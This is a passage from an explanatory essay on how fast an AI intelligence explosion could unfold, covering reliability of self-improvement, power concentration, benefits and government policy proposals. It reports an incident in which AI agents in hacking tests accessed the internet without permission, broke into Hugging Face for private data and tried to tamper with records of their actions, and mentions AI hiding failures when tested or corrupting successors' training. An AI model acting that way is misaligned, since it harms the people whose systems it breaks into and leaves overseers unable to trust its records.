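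Self-improvement requires extremely high reliability. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that must make a million consecutive changes to its own code without causing a catastrophe. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, each change must be about a hundred times safer.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to give the AI benevolent goals that it would want to keep. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and an AI that cares about people should likewise reject any change that would make it stop caring. But an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to protect them. They also thought engineers might be able to prove things about an AI's motives because computer code runs so predictably. That looks much harder now, because the motives of a language model, if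 it has any, lie in billions of trained numbers that nobody can read like a program.

Kokotajlo made a more practical version of the argument in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He said that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them, especially if the AI knows that people are testing it. Developers may also change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of these changes may force them to stop and restart a training run. Safety measures can add to development time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car. He thinks a few months would probably not be enough time to deal with all of this.

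One objection is that developers already have a series of weaker systems to learn from. In one case that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to do separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Investigators could study the incident, and OpenAI survived it. In Yudkowsky's early picture, a single seed AI goes from obscurity to superintelligence, so developers would have little chance to learn from such incidents.

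It is harder to judge how far the lessons carry over. A fix that stops today's agents from using a message board may do nothing to stop a system that can hide its plans completely. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance and the skill to spot problems. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. An AI with bad goals might also corrupt the training of its successors.

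AI could speed up safety research too. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in ten years, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. The first trustworthy ones would be difficult to get. If developers can't tell whether their human-level AI is honest, they can't rely on its safety research, and in a hard takeoff they would have only weeks to find out.

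A soft takeoff also has dangers. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that people had not used nuclear energy well, despite having many years to consider how to use it. A long takeoff also gives an arms race more time to continue, and Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win such a race.

Deliberate delay can even make a later takeoff faster. If countries agree to stop just short of self-improving AI but keep building data centres, the supply of computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every year and the agreement collapses after five years, the race restarts with 32 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo estimates that there might be ten or even a hundred times as much, and he proposes that the parties destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. A government seems unlikely to do this in a crisis, when it would most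 want to keep them.

These are good reasons not to treat a soft takeoff as safe. Its main advantage is still that people can change their approach after the first serious failure.

### Power

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could get that far ahead, but any lead gives a bigger advantage in a faster takeoff.

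Suppose two countries develop AI along the same path, with one six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, which is a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, which is a factor of 2^6, or 64. If the rival has 10,000 artificial engineers, the leader might have 14,000 in the first case and 640,000 in the second. With 14,000, the leader can do somewhat more of everything, but with 640,000 it could search for weaknesses in nearly every computer system its rival depends on and still have most of its engineers free for other work.

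In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain, which is a realistic gap. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports a real gap of about four months on Epoch AI's index, but adds that this is probably too low. A four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.3 with yearly doubling and 16 with monthly doubling.

A rival that saw a hard takeoff coming would have a strong reason to act early. If the leader's doubling time fell suddenly from a year to a month, the rival's disadvantage would grow from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 64 within six months, even if the rival later followed the same path. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could lead countries to threaten or launch a pre-emptive attack. A government's belief that a hard takeoff was about to happen could therefore cause a war, even if the takeoff never happened.

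The danger also exists within countries. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate is based on OpenAI having enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and on an AI using about 500,000 tokens for work that takes a person one day.

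A small group with secret access to such a workforce might use it to persuade key officials, or to run parts of the state that now need the cooperation of many people. Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would also be useful to a president trying to win a domestic political struggle.

Factories, experiments and institutions limit how fast anyone could use such an advantage. A country might design a much better missile in a day, but its rival would have two years to respond if the factory took that long to build. Chan and colleagues accept that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators must approve the results. In biology, an AI may have to learn from slow and costly tests on living things. AI may think a hundred times faster, but people still take in new ideas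 at the old speed, so Kokotajlo expects the pace of social change to fall somewhere between the two.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would rebuild the world in a week, but it is much weaker against forms of power that need no new factories. A cyberattack runs on existing computers, and persuasion needs only a way to reach people. A leader might not need better missiles if it could disable its rival's.

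Physical limits can also slow defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of a pandemic. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI, though defenders may still have to wait for their organisations to install the fixes. Physical limits therefore help when an attacker needs to build something, but may do harm when only the defender does.

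The balance of power might survive if rivals obtain similar AI within a few months, or if AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers. But in a takeoff of a few weeks, rivals who needed months to catch up would be too late.

### Benefits

Early forecasters also hoped that rapid self-improvement would bring large benefits. Good imagined a machine worth a million times as much as Keynes. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI smarter than people could help eradicate diseases, reduce the long-term risk of nuclear war and let people live richer, more meaningful lives.

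Solomonoff considered how people would cope with a century's worth of inventions in a single year. He wrote that any one of the great inventions of the past hundred years might take a person years to understand. He proposed that the machines explain each new technology in terms people could follow. If a machine couldn't do that, people would be foolish to use the technology.

He also hoped that machines would predict the social effects of new technologies, but he noted that publishing a prediction can change what happens. A machine might find two predictions about the same event, one that many people will be hurt and one that nobody will, either of which might come true if the machine announced it. Somebody would have to choose which to publish, or give the machine ethical guidelines for choosing. In a hard takeoff, with a century of decisions to make in a year, that person or machine would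 have enormous influence.

Chan and colleagues list similar benefits, including medical cures and factories that build things atom by atom, which an intelligence explosion could bring years or decades sooner. Slower progress might produce the same inventions later, so the gain from speed is only those years. If a disease kills a million people a year and a hard takeoff cures it five years earlier than a soft one would, the faster cure saves five million lives. But if the hard takeoff also adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million lives. Different guesses could reverse the comparison, but faster cures have to save a great many people to justify even a small extra risk of extinction.

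Physical limits further weaken the case for speed. If new drugs still need years of trials and new factories still take years to build, many of the benefits would arrive at about the same time whether the takeoff was hard or took two or three years. A hard takeoff would still bring the dangers that need only computers immediately.

### Policy

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Chan, called on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The news site Axios covered their warning on 28 September. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes Chan and colleagues' white paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

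The case for urgency rests partly on the returns to research, *r*. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, and assume that AI does all the research. On average, each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued, software quality would become infinite less than two months later. Governments would have well over a year to notice the acceleration, but the final stretch would be too short to pass new laws.

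The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and *r* must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. For two of the three fields, plausible values of *r* also include some below 1, at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues present an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, not a prediction.

They propose three kinds of preparation:

- **Finding out what is happening.** AI companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, how they divide their spending between people and computing, and what goes wrong when they use AI internally. Independent inspectors might test systems before a company uses them in its own research, or work inside the company permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.
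- **Being able to slow it down.** Governments could require safety measures before a company continues, limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They could also negotiate international agreements and fund research on how to check that everyone complies.
- **Coping with the results.** Governments would write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, strengthen defences against biological attack and protect the checks on their own power.

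The limit on how fast capabilities may increase is the measure that would most directly slow a takeoff. Reports and inspections would mainly reveal that one was under way, which helps only if someone can act in time. An annual report would be useless in a two-month takeoff. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their measures in advance and activate them when warning signs appear. This is sensible, but it requires governments to agree beforehand on which signs count. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic also show how difficult it is to measure even one company's pace.

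The powers could also do harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government using badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite, creating the concentration of power that the rules are meant to prevent. Slower progress would also delay cures. Four of the 22 authors are affiliated with companies that are trying to automate AI research or sell its products. Readers might suspect that the companies want rules that suit them, though this is less convincing because the proposals would expose those companies to inspectors and possible pauses.

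The oldest objection to limiting AI is that nobody could enforce the limit. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gives over competitors. Kokotajlo's group disagrees. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The proposal depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China.

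Kokotajlo argues that AI research needs too many chips to hide. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would later add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. This is a much better answer than anyone could have given in 2010, when researchers thought a breakthrough might come from a small team with a clever program. The argument would fail if better software let a small number of chips do the same work, and a hard takeoff would improve software faster than anything else.

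Even this slow path would be fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the economy is growing about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of this agreement or a similar one at 5 to 20 percent, and he thinks that even with one, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

A country could take some steps alone. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule might require AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. A company that had been using half its computing power for research would then have 60 percent less for experiments and artificial researchers combined. That would slow a takeoff driven by software without stopping people from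 using existing AI. But a company would make up the loss if its software became 2.5 times as efficient.
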